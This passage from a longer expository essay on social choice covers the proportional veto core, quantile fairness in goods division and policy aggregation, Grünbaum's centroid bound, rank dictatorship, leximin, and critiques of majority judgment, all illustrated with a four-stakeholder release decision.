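Fallback bargaining scores an option only by its lowest place in anyone's ranking, so one objector counts as much as forty. Hervé Moulin proposed giving groups veto power that grows with their size. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) motivates the idea with an example of 100 people, of whom 60 rank a over b over c and 40 rank b over c over a. Bucklin and majority rule both choose a. That may be reasonable if the group is electing a president, who would struggle to govern against a majority. But if the options are settlements of an armed dispute, a is unlikely to stop the violence.

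With m options and n stakeholders, Moulin gives a coalition of k members ⌈mk/n⌉ − 1 vetoes, the largest whole number below its proportional share. The coalition blocks an option x if there is a set of options that every member prefers to x and the coalition has enough vetoes to strike everything outside that set. The proportional veto core contains the options that no coalition can block. In the example, the 40 and the 60 have one veto each. The 40 strike a and the 60 strike c, so only b remains.

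In the release decision, a coalition of k stakeholders has k − 1 vetoes. The regulator and the affected group both rank F last, so together they can block it. The developer and the users can block W for the same reason. Nobody ranks S or L last, so no pair can block either option. To block S or L, three stakeholders would have to agree on two better options, or all four would have to agree on one. No such agreement exists, so the core consists of S and L.

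Moulin proved that the core is never empty. No scheme that treats people alike and always leaves at least one option can have a smaller core. The core can still be large. When Ianovski and Kondratev drew rankings at random for four voters and four options, the core contained 66% of the options on average. With a few options and very many voters, the average approaches 50%.

A group therefore needs a way to choose from the core. Stakeholders could take turns striking their least favourite option, but the result would depend on the order of turns. Once W and F are gone, the users would strike L, while the affected group would strike S. Ianovski and Kondratev suggest letting everyone "eat" from the bottom of their ranking at the same speed, with the last option left winning. Two stakeholders eat F and two eat W, so both options run out halfway through. The developer and the users then eat L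 while the regulator and the affected group eat S. These also run out together, so the procedure, which treats everyone alike, leaves L and S tied.

An option can be ranked low without being bad, which limits what vetoes based on rankings can achieve. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which almost everyone approves almost every option, yet the only option in the core is one that nobody approves. They fix this by barring people from helping to block an option they approve, but this requires knowing which options people approve, and rankings don't include that information.

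### Quantile fairness and the division of goods

An option's standing with a stakeholder is the share of the options, including itself, that the stakeholder ranks no higher than it. S has a standing of 0.75 with the developer, 1 with the users, 0.75 with the regulator and 0.5 with the affected group. An option is q-quantile fair if its standing is at least q with every stakeholder, so q is a quantile level within each ranking. S and L are both 0.5-quantile fair, while F and W are only 0.25-quantile fair. Fallback bargaining picks the option that is q-quantile fair for the highest q.

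If the list of options has no structure, a group of n stakeholders is guaranteed a level of only about 1/n. For example, if four stakeholders each rank a different one of four options last, no option does better than 0.25.

More is possible when the options have some structure, as they do when people divide a set of goods. *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) introduced quantile fairness for this problem. Each person compares their bundle with a random one, which includes each good with probability 1/n, where n is the number of people. A bundle is q-fair if it is at least as good as the random bundle with probability at least q. Checking this requires only each person's ranking of bundles.

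They also restate the problem in terms of vetoes. There are n^m ways to hand out m goods among n people, and each person lists the allocations they refuse. If the lists can contain anything, n people who each refuse 1/n of the allocations can together rule out all of them. If people care only about their own bundle and never mind receiving more, their lists overlap, so the lists can be much longer without ruling out everything. Babichenko and colleagues show that, however many people there are, each could refuse about 1/(2e), or 18%, of all allocations and still leave one that nobody refuses, provided that a version of the Erdős matching conjecture is true. The conjecture concerns how large families of sets can be before they must contain sets with no members in common.

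No guarantee can exceed 1/e, or about 37%, for large groups. If n people divide n − 1 valuable goods, somebody gets nothing, and that person's bundle is as good as the random one only if the random one is also empty. This happens with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which approaches 1/e as n grows. *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran, 2026) shows that the same conjecture implies a guarantee of 1/e, matching this limit. The paper also proves a result without the conjecture, using a weaker benchmark in which each good reaches a person with probability c/n instead of 1/n. For large groups c can be one tenth, and everyone can then receive a bundle that has about a 90% chance of being at least as good as the random one. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark bundle contains a tenth as many goods on average.

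### Policies as points in a polytope

A system that acts repeatedly can have too many possible courses of action for anyone to list and rank. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts quantile fairness to this case. It models the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agents, meaning everyone affected, share this world, but each has their own reward function, R_i(s, a), for taking action a in state s.

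If we add up the agents' rewards and find the best policy for the total, doubling one agent's rewards can change that policy, even though the agent's behaviour would not reveal the doubling, just as it would not reveal Jevons's thousandfold difference in feeling. Voting on policies directly would avoid this problem, but with 243 states and six actions, there are 6²⁴³ policies that always take the same action in a given state, a number with 190 digits.

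Alamdari and colleagues replace the list with a polytope, a many-dimensional convex figure with flat sides, in which each point represents a policy. The point's coordinates are the values d(s, a), the long-run share of time the policy spends in state s taking action a. These shares must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the rate at which the system enters each state must match the share of time it spends there. The possible sets of shares form a polytope because all of these conditions are linear. Agent i's expected return from a policy, J_i, is the sum of d(s, a) × R_i(s, a) over all states and actions.

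All policies that give an agent the same return lie on a flat slice through the polytope. On one side of the slice are the policies the agent likes less, and their share of the total volume serves as the policy's rank. Policy π is q-quantile fair if, for every agent i,

volume of policies with return at most J_i(π) ≥ q × total volume.

This is also the probability that a policy drawn at random from the polytope is no better for agent i than π. Multiplying an agent's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change any slice.

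To find the fairest policy, the algorithm picks a value of q. It then uses a standard method for estimating volumes to find each agent's threshold, the return that a share q of the policies do not exceed. Each threshold gives a linear constraint, so a linear program can check whether some policy meets them all. If one does, the algorithm tries a higher q, and otherwise a lower one, halving the interval each time. The proportional veto core can be adapted in a similar way, with each agent in turn removing the policies they rank lowest, up to roughly 1/n of the volume.

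### Why 37% is always possible

The guarantee comes from the polytope's centroid, its centre of mass. Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex body in d dimensions leaves at least (d/(d + 1))^d of the volume on each side. This fraction falls towards 1/e as d grows but always stays above it. Whatever an agent's rewards are, the policies it values the same as the centroid form such a cut. For each agent, therefore, more than 1/e of policies, or about 37%, are no better than the centroid.

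The argument doesn't depend on the number of agents or their preferences. This makes the guarantee robust, but the centroid is a compromise that isn't tailored to the agents. Alamdari and colleagues point out that a policy with a standing of 99% for every agent may exist while the centroid reaches only 37%, so they search for the highest q.

No higher level can be guaranteed in general. Consider a world with one state, four actions and four agents, each of whom dislikes a different action and is indifferent among the rest. Every policy takes some action at least a quarter of the time. For the agent who dislikes that action, at most (3/4)³ of all policies, or 42%, are no better than the chosen one. As the number of actions and agents grows, this figure falls toward 1/e. The claim in *Policy Aggregation* is correct, but the example printed there doesn't establish it, because each agent likes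 one action instead of disliking one, which gives about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

When Alamdari and colleagues published this result, its guarantee was twice as good as the one for allocating goods, and it was unconditional. Jain and colleagues have since raised the figure for goods to 1/e as well, but their result still depends on the conjecture. Unlike the goods, which are indivisible, actions can be mixed in any proportion, so the set of policies is convex and Grünbaum's theorem applies.

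### Voting rules that are hard to compute

Other voting rules also have versions based on volume, but some are much harder to compute. Plurality rule would pick the policy that is ideal for the most agents. Alamdari and colleagues show that finding this policy is as hard as finding the largest set of points in a network with no links among them. In their construction, each agent is a point, and each link between two points is a state in which those two agents want opposite actions. No policy is ideal for two linked agents, so the best policy is ideal for the largest set of agents with no links among them. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly √n of the best.

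Suppose each agent accepts any policy with a standing of at least α, and the goal is to find a policy that as many agents as possible accept. If α is at most 1/e, some policy is acceptable to every agent, and the search described above finds it. If α is above 7/8, the problem is NP-hard. The results don't settle how hard it is for values in between.

A volume version of Borda scores each policy by adding up its standings with all the agents, instead of counting places. Alamdari and colleagues do not know how hard this rule is to compute exactly. However, a q-quantile fair policy gets at least a fraction q of the highest possible Borda score, because with n agents its standings add up to at least qn, and no policy can score more than n.

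### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who watches over five warehouses. Each warehouse is normal, at risk or having an incident, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. At each step the inspector either visits one warehouse, which returns it to normal, or visits none. Neglected warehouses tend to get worse. Each agent loses reward when an incident occurs at a warehouse it cares about, and a random factor multiplies each agent's losses. With five agents, the largest possible factor is twenty times the smallest.

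In one scenario, five agents each care about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten agents care about random subsets of the warehouses. The figures below are averages over ten simulated environments, with each agent's returns rescaled so that their worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. The Gini index measures inequality between agents, so lower is better. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of their returns, so higher is better, and it falls sharply if any agent's return is close to 0.

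| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total return | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Highest minimum return | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Most acceptances, α = 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Most acceptances, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda by volume | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Highest quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

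The rule that maximises the quantile level produces the most equal results. Its lead over Borda is within the margin of error with five agents but clear with ten. With ten agents, its Nash welfare is slightly lower than Borda's, though the difference could be noise. The rule that maximises total return almost ignores one agent.

The comparison is harsh on the two rules that use returns directly, because they received the returns with the random factors still in them, while the scoring removed those factors. If the factors are arbitrary, as they would be when someone infers rewards from behaviour, this is a fair test, and it shows how badly such rules can go wrong. But if an incident really is twenty times worse for one agent than for another, a rule should take that difference into account, and the scores penalise it for doing so. It would have been useful to also test a rule that maximises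 the total of the rescaled returns, to separate the benefit of using ranks from the benefit of putting everyone on the same scale.

### Duplicates change the standings

An option's standing depends on which other options are on the list. The earlier example added L′, a near-duplicate that everyone ranks just below L. Someone could equally well have proposed S′, which everyone ranks just below S. Ties under the Bucklin rule go to the option with more supporters.

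| | Original list | L′ added | S′ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest standing of S | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Lowest standing of L | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fallback bargaining | S and L | L | S |
| Bucklin rule | S | L | S |
| Proportional veto core | S and L | S and L | S |

Adding L′ puts another option below L for the developer and the users, the two stakeholders who like L least, so L's lowest standing rises from 2/4 to 3/5. The affected group ranks L′ above S, so it still ranks only F below S, and S's lowest standing falls from 2/4 to 2/5. Adding S′ has the reverse effect. Whoever drafts the list can therefore determine whether S or L is chosen without changing how anyone ranks the two, much as they can under Borda.

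Adding S′ pushes L out of the veto core, but adding L′ does not push S out. With S′ on the list, the developer and the users both prefer the same three options to L, and their two vetoes are enough to strike L and the one other option. Pushing S out in the same way takes three near-duplicates of L. The list then has seven options, so the regulator and the affected group have three vetoes, exactly enough to strike S, F and W.

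Counting last places is even easier to exploit. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) proves that under the veto rule, another name for antiplurality, adding enough copies of any losing option lets it win. Only the regulator and the affected group rank F last. If F came in three versions, those two stakeholders could rank at most two of them last, and the third would tie with S and L for first.

Measuring volume instead of counting options doesn't remove the problem. Suppose an inspector divides the day between warehouses A and B, whose owners each want as much of the time as possible. The policies form a line segment, and an even split reaches the highest quantile level. Now suppose the designers record visits to A under two labels, one for each entrance, though nobody cares which one the inspector uses. The policies then form a triangle. If A receives a total share y of the day, its owner's standing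 is y² and the other owner's is 1 − y². These are equal when y is about 0.71, so A now gets about 71% of the inspector's time. Both owners still have a standing of one half, so by that measure the policy is as fair as before.

### Choosing the weights deliberately

Later work treats this dependence as a design choice. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) studies how a group can select a shared statement when a language model can write endlessly many. It starts from the Habermas machine, which drafts statements for a divided group and chooses among them with the Schulze rule, a relative of Condorcet's method. The paper replaces that rule with the veto core and measures the size of a set of statements by the probability that the model would generate one of them. A coalition with 30% of the people can then block a statement if its members all prefer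 more than 70% of what the model writes to it. In practice, the paper adds a small slack, ε, to the 70%.

Finding a suitable statement takes little information. The algorithm draws a sample of statements and repeatedly lets a random person strike the one they like least, until a single statement is left. The numbers of statements and strikes grow roughly as 1/ε² and do not depend on the size of the population.

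Chooi and colleagues tested several rules on 100 statements about each of six political topics, with a language model playing 100 different people. They gave each rule only 20 people and 20 statements, and scored it by the smallest slack at which its choice entered the core for everybody. On abortion, the eating procedure needed an average slack of 0.0008, Borda 0.0075, Schulze 0.0108 and plurality 0.0865. A randomly chosen statement needed 0.0609. The eating procedure's lead is unsurprising because it is a veto rule judged by a veto standard. It is more informative that Borda came second and that plurality did worse than random choice on every topic.

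They defend the dependence on duplicates with an example. A model writes 99 neutral statements, which people regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority, which a slim majority prefers. A rule that ignores duplicates treats this as a choice between two statements and picks the insult. The veto core lets the minority block the insult because the insult makes up only 1% of what the model writes.

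This is a good reply when the weights have a meaning that people accept in advance. The frequency of neutral statements may well be evidence of what is normal to say. The number of application forms in a release plan has no such meaning, and neither does the number of labels for a warehouse's entrances. Chooi and colleagues agree that voters must find the distribution acceptable, and they show that equal weighting can fail too. If 99 people care only about the point 0 on a line from 0 to 1, and one person cares only about 1, weighting the line equally gives those two points zero weight.

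### How strength of preference returns

Chooi and colleagues also consider weighting each option by the total utility people get from it, which makes popular options harder to veto. The votes are still rankings, but the weights depend on cardinal utilities, which rankings leave out, and on comparing those utilities between people.

*Policy Aggregation* uses cardinal information less visibly. Its agents rank policies by expected return, so how they rank mixtures depends on the size of the gaps between outcomes. Suppose the stakeholders could choose any lottery over the four release plans, and the developer's utilities for F, S, L and W are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The lotteries the developer prefers to S fill the corner around F in the polytope of all lotteries. This corner extends from F all the way to S, half of the way to L and a third of the way to W. Its volume is 1 × ½ × ⅓, or one sixth of the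 total, so S has a standing of 83%. Other utilities can change this standing without changing the developer's ranking of the four plans. The standing is 73% with utilities of 16, 9, 4 and 1, and above 99.9% with 100, 99, 2 and 1.

The method is therefore ordinal only with respect to complete policies, and working out the ranking requires knowing each agent's reward function up to a choice of unit and zero. It has the advantage of not comparing one agent's units with another's. Blackorby and Bossert showed that cardinal utilities add nothing to rankings without such comparisons, but their result doesn't apply here because a volume depends on more than the two policies being compared.

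Choosing among tied policies can reintroduce comparisons between agents. Many policies may be fair at the highest level of q, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest sum of expected returns, which ensures that no other policy is better for one agent and at least as good for the rest. But if the returns are in their original units, doubling one agent's rewards can change the choice, which the method was meant to prevent. Rescaling the returns to run from 0 to 1 fixes this, but it assumes that the difference between the worst and best policies matters equally to every agent. A group could avoid both problems by choosing the tied policy with the highest second-lowest standing, then comparing the third-lowest if policies are still tied, and so on.

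## Quantiles taken across stakeholders on a shared scale

Near-duplicates can change an option's standing because its standing depends on the other options on the list. Stakeholders can avoid this by grading each option on a fixed scale. In the release decision, suppose they all grade the plans from 1 (disastrous) to 5 (excellent), and each grade means the same thing whoever gives it. Welfare levels are then comparable between stakeholders, but differences in welfare are not.

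| Plan | Developer | Users | Regulator | Affected group | Sorted grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2, 4, 4, 5 |
| L | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3, 3, 4, 5 |
| F | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 4, 5 |
| W | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1, 1, 2, 5 |

Each stakeholder's grades agree with its earlier ranking. A quantile rule sorts each plan's grades from lowest to highest and compares plans by the grade at a fixed position. If the group uses the lowest grade, licensed-only release (L) wins with 3, ahead of staged release (S) with 2. If it uses the second lowest, the lower median, S wins by 4 to 3. The third lowest leaves S, L and F tied at 4, and the highest leaves all four plans tied at 5. The stakeholders' opinions don't change, so the choice between S and L depends only on which position the group uses.

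Like any quantile, the grade at each position depends only on the order of the grades, so the group needs to know that a 4 from the developer is higher than a 3 from the users, but not by how much. An average also depends on the gaps between grades. S and L both average 3.75, but S moves ahead if we square every grade, and L moves ahead if we widen the gap between 2 and 3 by adding 1 to each of the top three grades.

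Adding a near-duplicate also no longer changes how the other plans compare. L′ would receive practically the same grades as L, and the grades of S and L would stay the same. This holds only if stakeholders judge each plan against a fixed standard rather than against the other plans.

### Why only fixed positions survive relabelling

Chambers (2007), in *Ordinal aggregation and quantiles*, studies rules that turn a list of comparable welfare levels into a single level for the group. His main condition is ordinal covariance, which requires the group's level to be on the same scale as everyone else's. For any increasing relabelling φ,

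f(φ(u₁), …, φ(uₙ)) = φ(f(u₁, …, uₙ)).

He adds monotonicity, a mild form of the Pareto principle under which raising individual levels never lowers the group's level. Balinski and Laraki (2007) prove a closely related result for grades in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*. If a continuous rule also treats people alike, it must always return the level at the same position in the sorted list.

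A rule that satisfies ordinal covariance must return one of the grades that somebody gave. Suppose a rule turned S's grades of 2, 4, 4 and 5 into a group grade of 3. Relabeling the scale so that 3 becomes 3.5, while 2, 4 and 5 stay the same, changes none of the four grades, so the result must still be 3. But ordinal covariance requires the result to be 3.5, which is a contradiction.

We still have to show that the position is always the same. If two lists without ties put the stakeholders in the same order, an increasing relabelling turns one list into the other, so the rule must pick the same stakeholder's grade in both. Because the rule treats stakeholders equally, it can't matter who occupies which place, so the rule picks the same position in every list without ties. Monotonicity extends this to lists with ties, because any such list lies between two lists without ties, one slightly higher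 and one slightly lower. The proof needs further grades between the existing ones, which a five-point scale lacks. Balinski and Laraki supply them by treating the scale as part of a continuous interval, since many different sets of numbers could stand for the same five words.

Chambers allows stakeholders to be treated unequally. His quantiles give weights to groups of stakeholders, and a group's weight need not be the sum of its members' weights. For example, a rule could take the lower of the developer's and regulator's grades, take the lower of the users' and affected group's grades, and return the higher of the two. No set of individual weights produces that rule. An additional condition makes each group's weight the sum of its members' individual weights.

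An earlier working paper, *Quantiles and Medians* (2005), adds the requirement that reversing the scale must reverse the result, which singles out a generalised median. If stakeholders are also treated equally, the chosen position must be equally far from both ends of the list. A list of four grades has no such position, so a group of four stakeholders must choose between the worse and the better of the two middle grades.

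### The rank dictator

A group that wants to rank the plans without grading each one has hardly any more rules to choose from. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, credits Louis Gevers with showing in 1979 that if only levels are comparable and the ranking treats people alike, the welfare at one fixed position, counted from the worst off, decides the ranking. This is called a rank dictatorship, and different stakeholders may hold the deciding position under different plans. For example, the second-lowest grade belongs to the developer or the regulator under S and to the developer or the users under L.

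If the ranking is continuous, the result follows from the relabelling argument. Suppose the group compares plans only by their grades and prefers a plan that everyone grades higher. Then for any plan, there is a level c such that the group is indifferent between that plan and one that everyone grades c. A plan that everyone grades above c would be better than the original plan, one that everyone grades below c would be worse, and continuity rules out a jump between them. Relabelling everyone's scale must preserve the indifference, so it must relabel c in the same way. Therefore c satisfies ordinal covariance and must be the grade at a fixed position.

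An equity condition associated with Peter Hammond selects the lowest position. Suppose two plans differ for only two people, one of whom is worse off than the other under both plans. If they disagree about which plan is better, the group must not rank the worse-off person's preferred plan lower. Ranking plans by any higher position can violate this condition, because a gain at that position can raise a plan's rank despite a loss at the bottom. Roberts concludes that comparable levels, equal treatment and a condition of this kind lead to maximin, the rule that ranks plans by their lowest grade.

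### Leximin

Maximin can violate the strict Pareto principle, under which a plan is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose a revised licence raises the users' grade for L from 3 to 5 and leaves the other grades unchanged. The lowest grade is still the developer's 3, so maximin ranks the two versions equally.

Leximin repairs this by comparing the lowest grades first, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. The sorted grades are 3, 4, 5, 5 for the revised licence and 3, 3, 4, 5 for the original, so leximin picks the revision for its higher second-lowest grade. Leximin is not continuous, so the argument for a rank dictator doesn't exclude it. If the revision also lowered the developer's grade from 3 to 2.99, or by any smaller amount, leximin would switch to the original licence.

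Comparing S with L shows how Hammond's condition leads to leximin. Equal treatment lets us work with the sorted grades, which are 2, 4, 4, 5 for S and 3, 3, 4, 5 for L. Compared with S, a hypothetical plan with grades of 2.5, 2.9, 4 and 5 raises the worst-off from 2 to 2.5 and lowers the next from 4 to 2.9. Their order stays the same, so the plan is at least as good as S by Hammond's condition. L is better than the hypothetical plan by the strict Pareto principle, so L must be better than S. The lower median ranks S above L, so it violates one of the assumptions. Repeating this argument with one person after another lets a gain at the bottom outweigh losses to everybody else.

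D'Aspremont and Gevers give a theorem with a much weaker equity condition, which requires only that the group side with a worse-off person in at least one case of this sort. They also assume separability, which requires that people who have the same level under two plans not affect how the group ranks those plans. When there are more than two people and only levels are comparable, only two rules satisfy separability, the strict Pareto principle and a minimal symmetry condition: leximin and its mirror image, leximax, which starts from the best-off. The equity condition rules out leximax, so only leximin satisfies all four conditions.

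The usual objection to leximin is that it gives the slightest gain for the worst-off absolute priority over large losses to everyone else. It prefers grades of 3, 3, 3, 3 to grades of 2, 5, 5, 5, and would do so even if a million people were at 5. A defender can't answer that the gain from 2 to 3 is large, because the scale doesn't measure the size of the steps between grades.

### Majority judgment

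The best-known rule that uses the middle position is majority judgment, a voting method by Balinski and Laraki. Voters grade every candidate in words, such as "excellent" or "poor", and each candidate's majority grade is the median, or the lower median if the number of voters is even. Using the lower median rewards consensus, since a plan graded 3 and 3 beats one graded 2 and 4. In the release decision, F would have tied with S and L under the upper median, even though two of the four stakeholders grade it 1.

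To break a tie, the method removes one copy of the majority grade from each candidate's list and takes the median again. F and W both have a majority grade of 1. Removing a 1 from each leaves 1, 4, 5 for F and 1, 2, 5 for W, so F ranks higher. The full order is S, L, F, W.

Ties are common in a large electorate, and a quicker way to break them is to compare the shares of voters who graded each candidate above and below the tied grade. Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, illustrates this with a French poll of 737 people before the 2012 presidential election. François Hollande and François Bayrou both had a majority grade of "good". Hollande had 45.05% of voters above that grade and 43.28% below it, while Bayrou had 34.06% above and 40.71% below. The largest of these four groups was the voters who graded Hollande above "good", so he ranked first. Bayrou, a centrist, ranked second, up from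 fifth under plurality rule, and Marine Le Pen fell from third to eighth. Laraki also reports real uses of the method, including a left-wing primary in 2022 with about 400,000 participants and the election of fellows at the British Academy.

Much of the case for majority judgment rests on its resistance to exaggeration. A voter whose grade is already above the final one can't raise it by grading higher, and a voter below it can't lower it by grading lower. Honest grading is therefore the best strategy for anyone who wants the final grade to be as close as possible to the one they think right. Balinski and Laraki prove that, among continuous rules that meet their basic conditions, only those that take the grade at a fixed position in the sorted list resist exaggeration in this way. With four stakeholders, there are eight possible ways to interfere, because each might be able to raise the result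 and might be able to lower it. An average can allow all eight, but a fixed position allows at most five.

The protection is weaker when a voter cares about who wins. The regulator prefers L to S. If it lowered its grade for S from 4 to 1, S's lower median would fall from 4 to 2 and L would win. It could not also raise L's median, because its grade for L is already above that median. Balinski and Laraki prove that no rule of this kind prevents such manipulation altogether, and that the only rules that never let a voter both lower the winner's final grade and raise that of a rival they prefer are those that take the grade at a fixed position.

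### The critics' examples

*The strange "Majority Judgment"* (Laslier, 2018) describes an electorate of 101 people who grade two candidates out of 20. Fifty give A 20 and B 11, another fifty give A 9 and B 0, and the last voter gives A 9 and B 10. The median grade is 9 for A and 10 for B, so B wins, although 100 of the 101 voters grade A 9 points higher than B.

Balinski (2018), in *Réponse à des Critiques du Jugement Majoritaire*, replies that the example is extremely improbable, because a single voter could move A's median anywhere between 9 and 20. Laraki defends the departure from majority preference itself, with what he calls the domination paradox:

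| Share of voters | 10% | 30% | 36% | 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | Excellent | Excellent | Acceptable | Inadequate |
| Candidate B | Acceptable | Inadequate | Excellent | Acceptable |

Here 60% prefer B to A, so B wins under majority rule. But A has more "excellent" grades (40% against 36%) and fewer "inadequate" ones (24% against 30%), so Laraki thinks A should win.

If grades mean the same to everyone, this is a serious objection to majority rule. But Laslier's example still counts against the median. If we sort each candidate's grades there, ignoring who gave them, A is ahead at 100 of the 101 positions. B leads only at the middle position, which is the one that determines the median. So majority judgment can pick a candidate who is behind at every position except the middle, though never one who is behind at all of them.

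The no-show paradox occurs when people get a worse result by voting than by staying away. In Laslier's version, nine friends choose between restaurants A and B.

| Grade | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0 |
| Very good | 2 | 2 |
| Good | 0 | 2 |
| Quite good | 3 | 0 |
| Acceptable | 3 | 2 |
| Mediocre | 0 | 1 |
| To be rejected | 0 | 2 |

A's median grade is "quite good" and B's is "acceptable", so the friends choose A. Two latecomers then grade A "excellent" and B "very good". The median is now the sixth grade from the top instead of the fifth. A's median stays at "quite good", but B's rises to "good", so the friends switch to B, which both latecomers like less than A.

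The same example shows a violation of separability. If the latecomers grade both restaurants "excellent", the group chooses B, but if they grade both "acceptable", it chooses A, even though they don't care which one wins in either case. Balinski rejects separability, arguing that someone who finds both options excellent expresses a different opinion from someone who finds both inadequate. That is true, but it doesn't explain why equal praise for both restaurants should favour B.

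Balinski's better reply is that the paradox occurs only when there is a gap in the grades exactly at the middle. Here, nobody graded B "quite good". He reports that no experiment with a hundred or more voters has produced such a gap. The latecomers also saw little difference between the restaurants. If they had graded A "good" or better and B "acceptable" or worse, A would have won. Laraki adds that every method that always elects a Condorcet winner can produce the same paradox, so critics can't fairly demand that a method both elect Condorcet winners and avoid the paradox.

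These replies work well for a national election but not for a small committee, where gaps between the middle grades are common. F's two middle grades are 1 and 4, so a fifth stakeholder who gave it 4 would raise its median from 1 to 4.

*Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (Kemm, 2023) describes a class of 21 students choosing an outing with the grades "cool!", "nice", "ok" and "help, no!". All but one prefer a ropes course to the zoo, yet the zoo can win. Suppose ten eager students grade the course "cool!" and the zoo "nice", ten reluctant students grade the course "ok" and the zoo "help, no!", and the last student grades the course "ok" and the zoo "nice". The zoo wins, but the ropes course would have won if one eager student had stayed at home.

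Kemm favours a version with only three grades, such as positive, neutral and negative. If a candidate has more positive than negative grades, its score is the number of positive ones; otherwise, it is minus the number of negative ones. A new voter who grades A above B can't lower A's score or raise B's, so the paradox disappears. If we treat 4 and 5 as positive, 3 as neutral and the rest as negative, S scores 3, L 2, F −2 and W −3, so S still wins. However, 2 and 1 become the same grade, which removes the difference between the affected group's grades for S and F.

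### Whether a grade means the same to everyone

All these rules depend on a shared scale. Balinski and Laraki prove that no method of grading is acceptable without one, as an example with two judges shows. Suppose the judges give plan X grades of 2 and 4, and plan Y grades of 4 and 2. Treating the judges alike makes the plans tie. If the judges' scales are unrelated, relabeling each scale separately must preserve the tie. But if the first judge's 2 becomes 1 and the second judge's 4 becomes 3, X has 1 and 3, while Y still has 4 and 2. Y is then ahead at both positions in the sorted lists, so it must win, which contradicts the tie.

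People who agree about the facts can still use the same words differently. In *Vocabulary aggregation*, LiCalzi and Yasar (2026) give the example of three professors who turn exam scores into letter grades. A score of 42 earns a C from the first, a B from the second and a D from the third. The professors can form a common scheme by taking the median of their three cut-offs for each letter. The boundaries are then 20, 40, 55 and 70, and 42 is a C. This works because the professors all grade from the same 0 to 100 score, whereas the release stakeholders have no such shared score for how well each of them would fare.

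A small difference in how stakeholders use the grades can change their decision. Suppose the affected group has the same views but uses low grades more sparingly, so it gives S a 3 instead of a 2. It still ranks the plans W, L, S, F, so any rule that uses only the separate rankings gives the same result. But the lowest grade of S is now 3, level with L, and leximin switches from L to S because S's second-lowest grade is 4 and L's is 3. The group that the minimum was protecting now gets S, although it still prefers L, because it used the grades differently.

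Laraki replies that other ballots are worse, since two "excellent" grades have more in common than two first places, which might go to an excellent candidate and a mediocre one. That is a fair defence of grades against rankings, but it doesn't show that a developer's 3 is higher than an affected group's 2. Balinski and Laraki say the general problem of defining a common language is open. Even experts may use only part of the scale they are given. Balinski and Laraki report that at a 2006 wine competition near Bordeaux, with 60 judges and 1,247 wines, 97% of the grades fell into three of the five levels.

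### Ruin below the median

Laslier's deeper criticism is that using the median means finding the half of the population that is easiest to satisfy, applying maximin to that half, and neglecting the rest. For S, that group is the developer, the users and the regulator, and the lower median is the lowest of their three grades. Balinski answers that one could equally say using the median neglects the top half, in which case everybody is neglected. He thinks nobody is, because anyone who arrives, leaves or changes a grade can shift the middle.

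The median counts everyone, but only by which side of the middle their grade falls on. Suppose the group consists of 101 individuals instead of four parties. Full release would be good for 51 users, who grade it 4, and would ruin the other 50 people, who grade it 1. Everyone grades licensed-only release 3. The medians are 4 and 3, so full release wins. The medians would be the same if the 50 had graded full release 3. If one of the users joined the people facing ruin, the median for full release would drop to 1 and licensed-only release would win.

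Among the four parties, the affected group is in the same position as those 50. S wins under the lower median whatever grades the group gives to S, L and W. The group could change the winner only by giving a high grade to F, the plan it likes least.

How troubling this is depends on what the grades measure. Balinski insists that they are judgments of merit, not utilities. He traces the use of the median to Francis Galton, who in 1907 studied a competition to guess the weight of an ox's meat. If all the stakeholders are estimating the same thing, a lone 1 is probably a mistake, and it is sensible to ignore how low it is. But if each is reporting how it would fare, the lone 1 may come from the only party that would be harmed.

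A group that treats grades as measures of welfare can choose a quantile below the median. Its choice determines how many people an option can ruin and still receive a good overall grade. With 101 people, that number is up to 50 if the group uses the median, up to ten if it uses the eleventh-lowest grade, and none if it uses the minimum. With four stakeholders, there is no position between the lower median, where an option can ruin one person and still get a good grade, and the minimum, where the harshest grader decides.

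## Quantiles taken over uncertain outcomes

The last section graded each release plan as if its result were known. Stakeholders usually have to choose a plan before they know its result. In that case, a quantile rule can compare plans by their possible outcomes.

Suppose the users rank four possible outcomes and estimate their chances under full release (F) and staged release (S).

| Outcome | F | S | F: this or worse | S: this or worse |
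|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Little change | 30% | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| Moderate benefit | 40% | 55% | 80% | 95% |
| Large benefit | 20% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

The lower τ-quantile is the worst outcome at which the accumulated probability reaches τ. If X is the uncertain outcome,

Q_τ(X) = the smallest x such that P(X ≤ x) ≥ τ.

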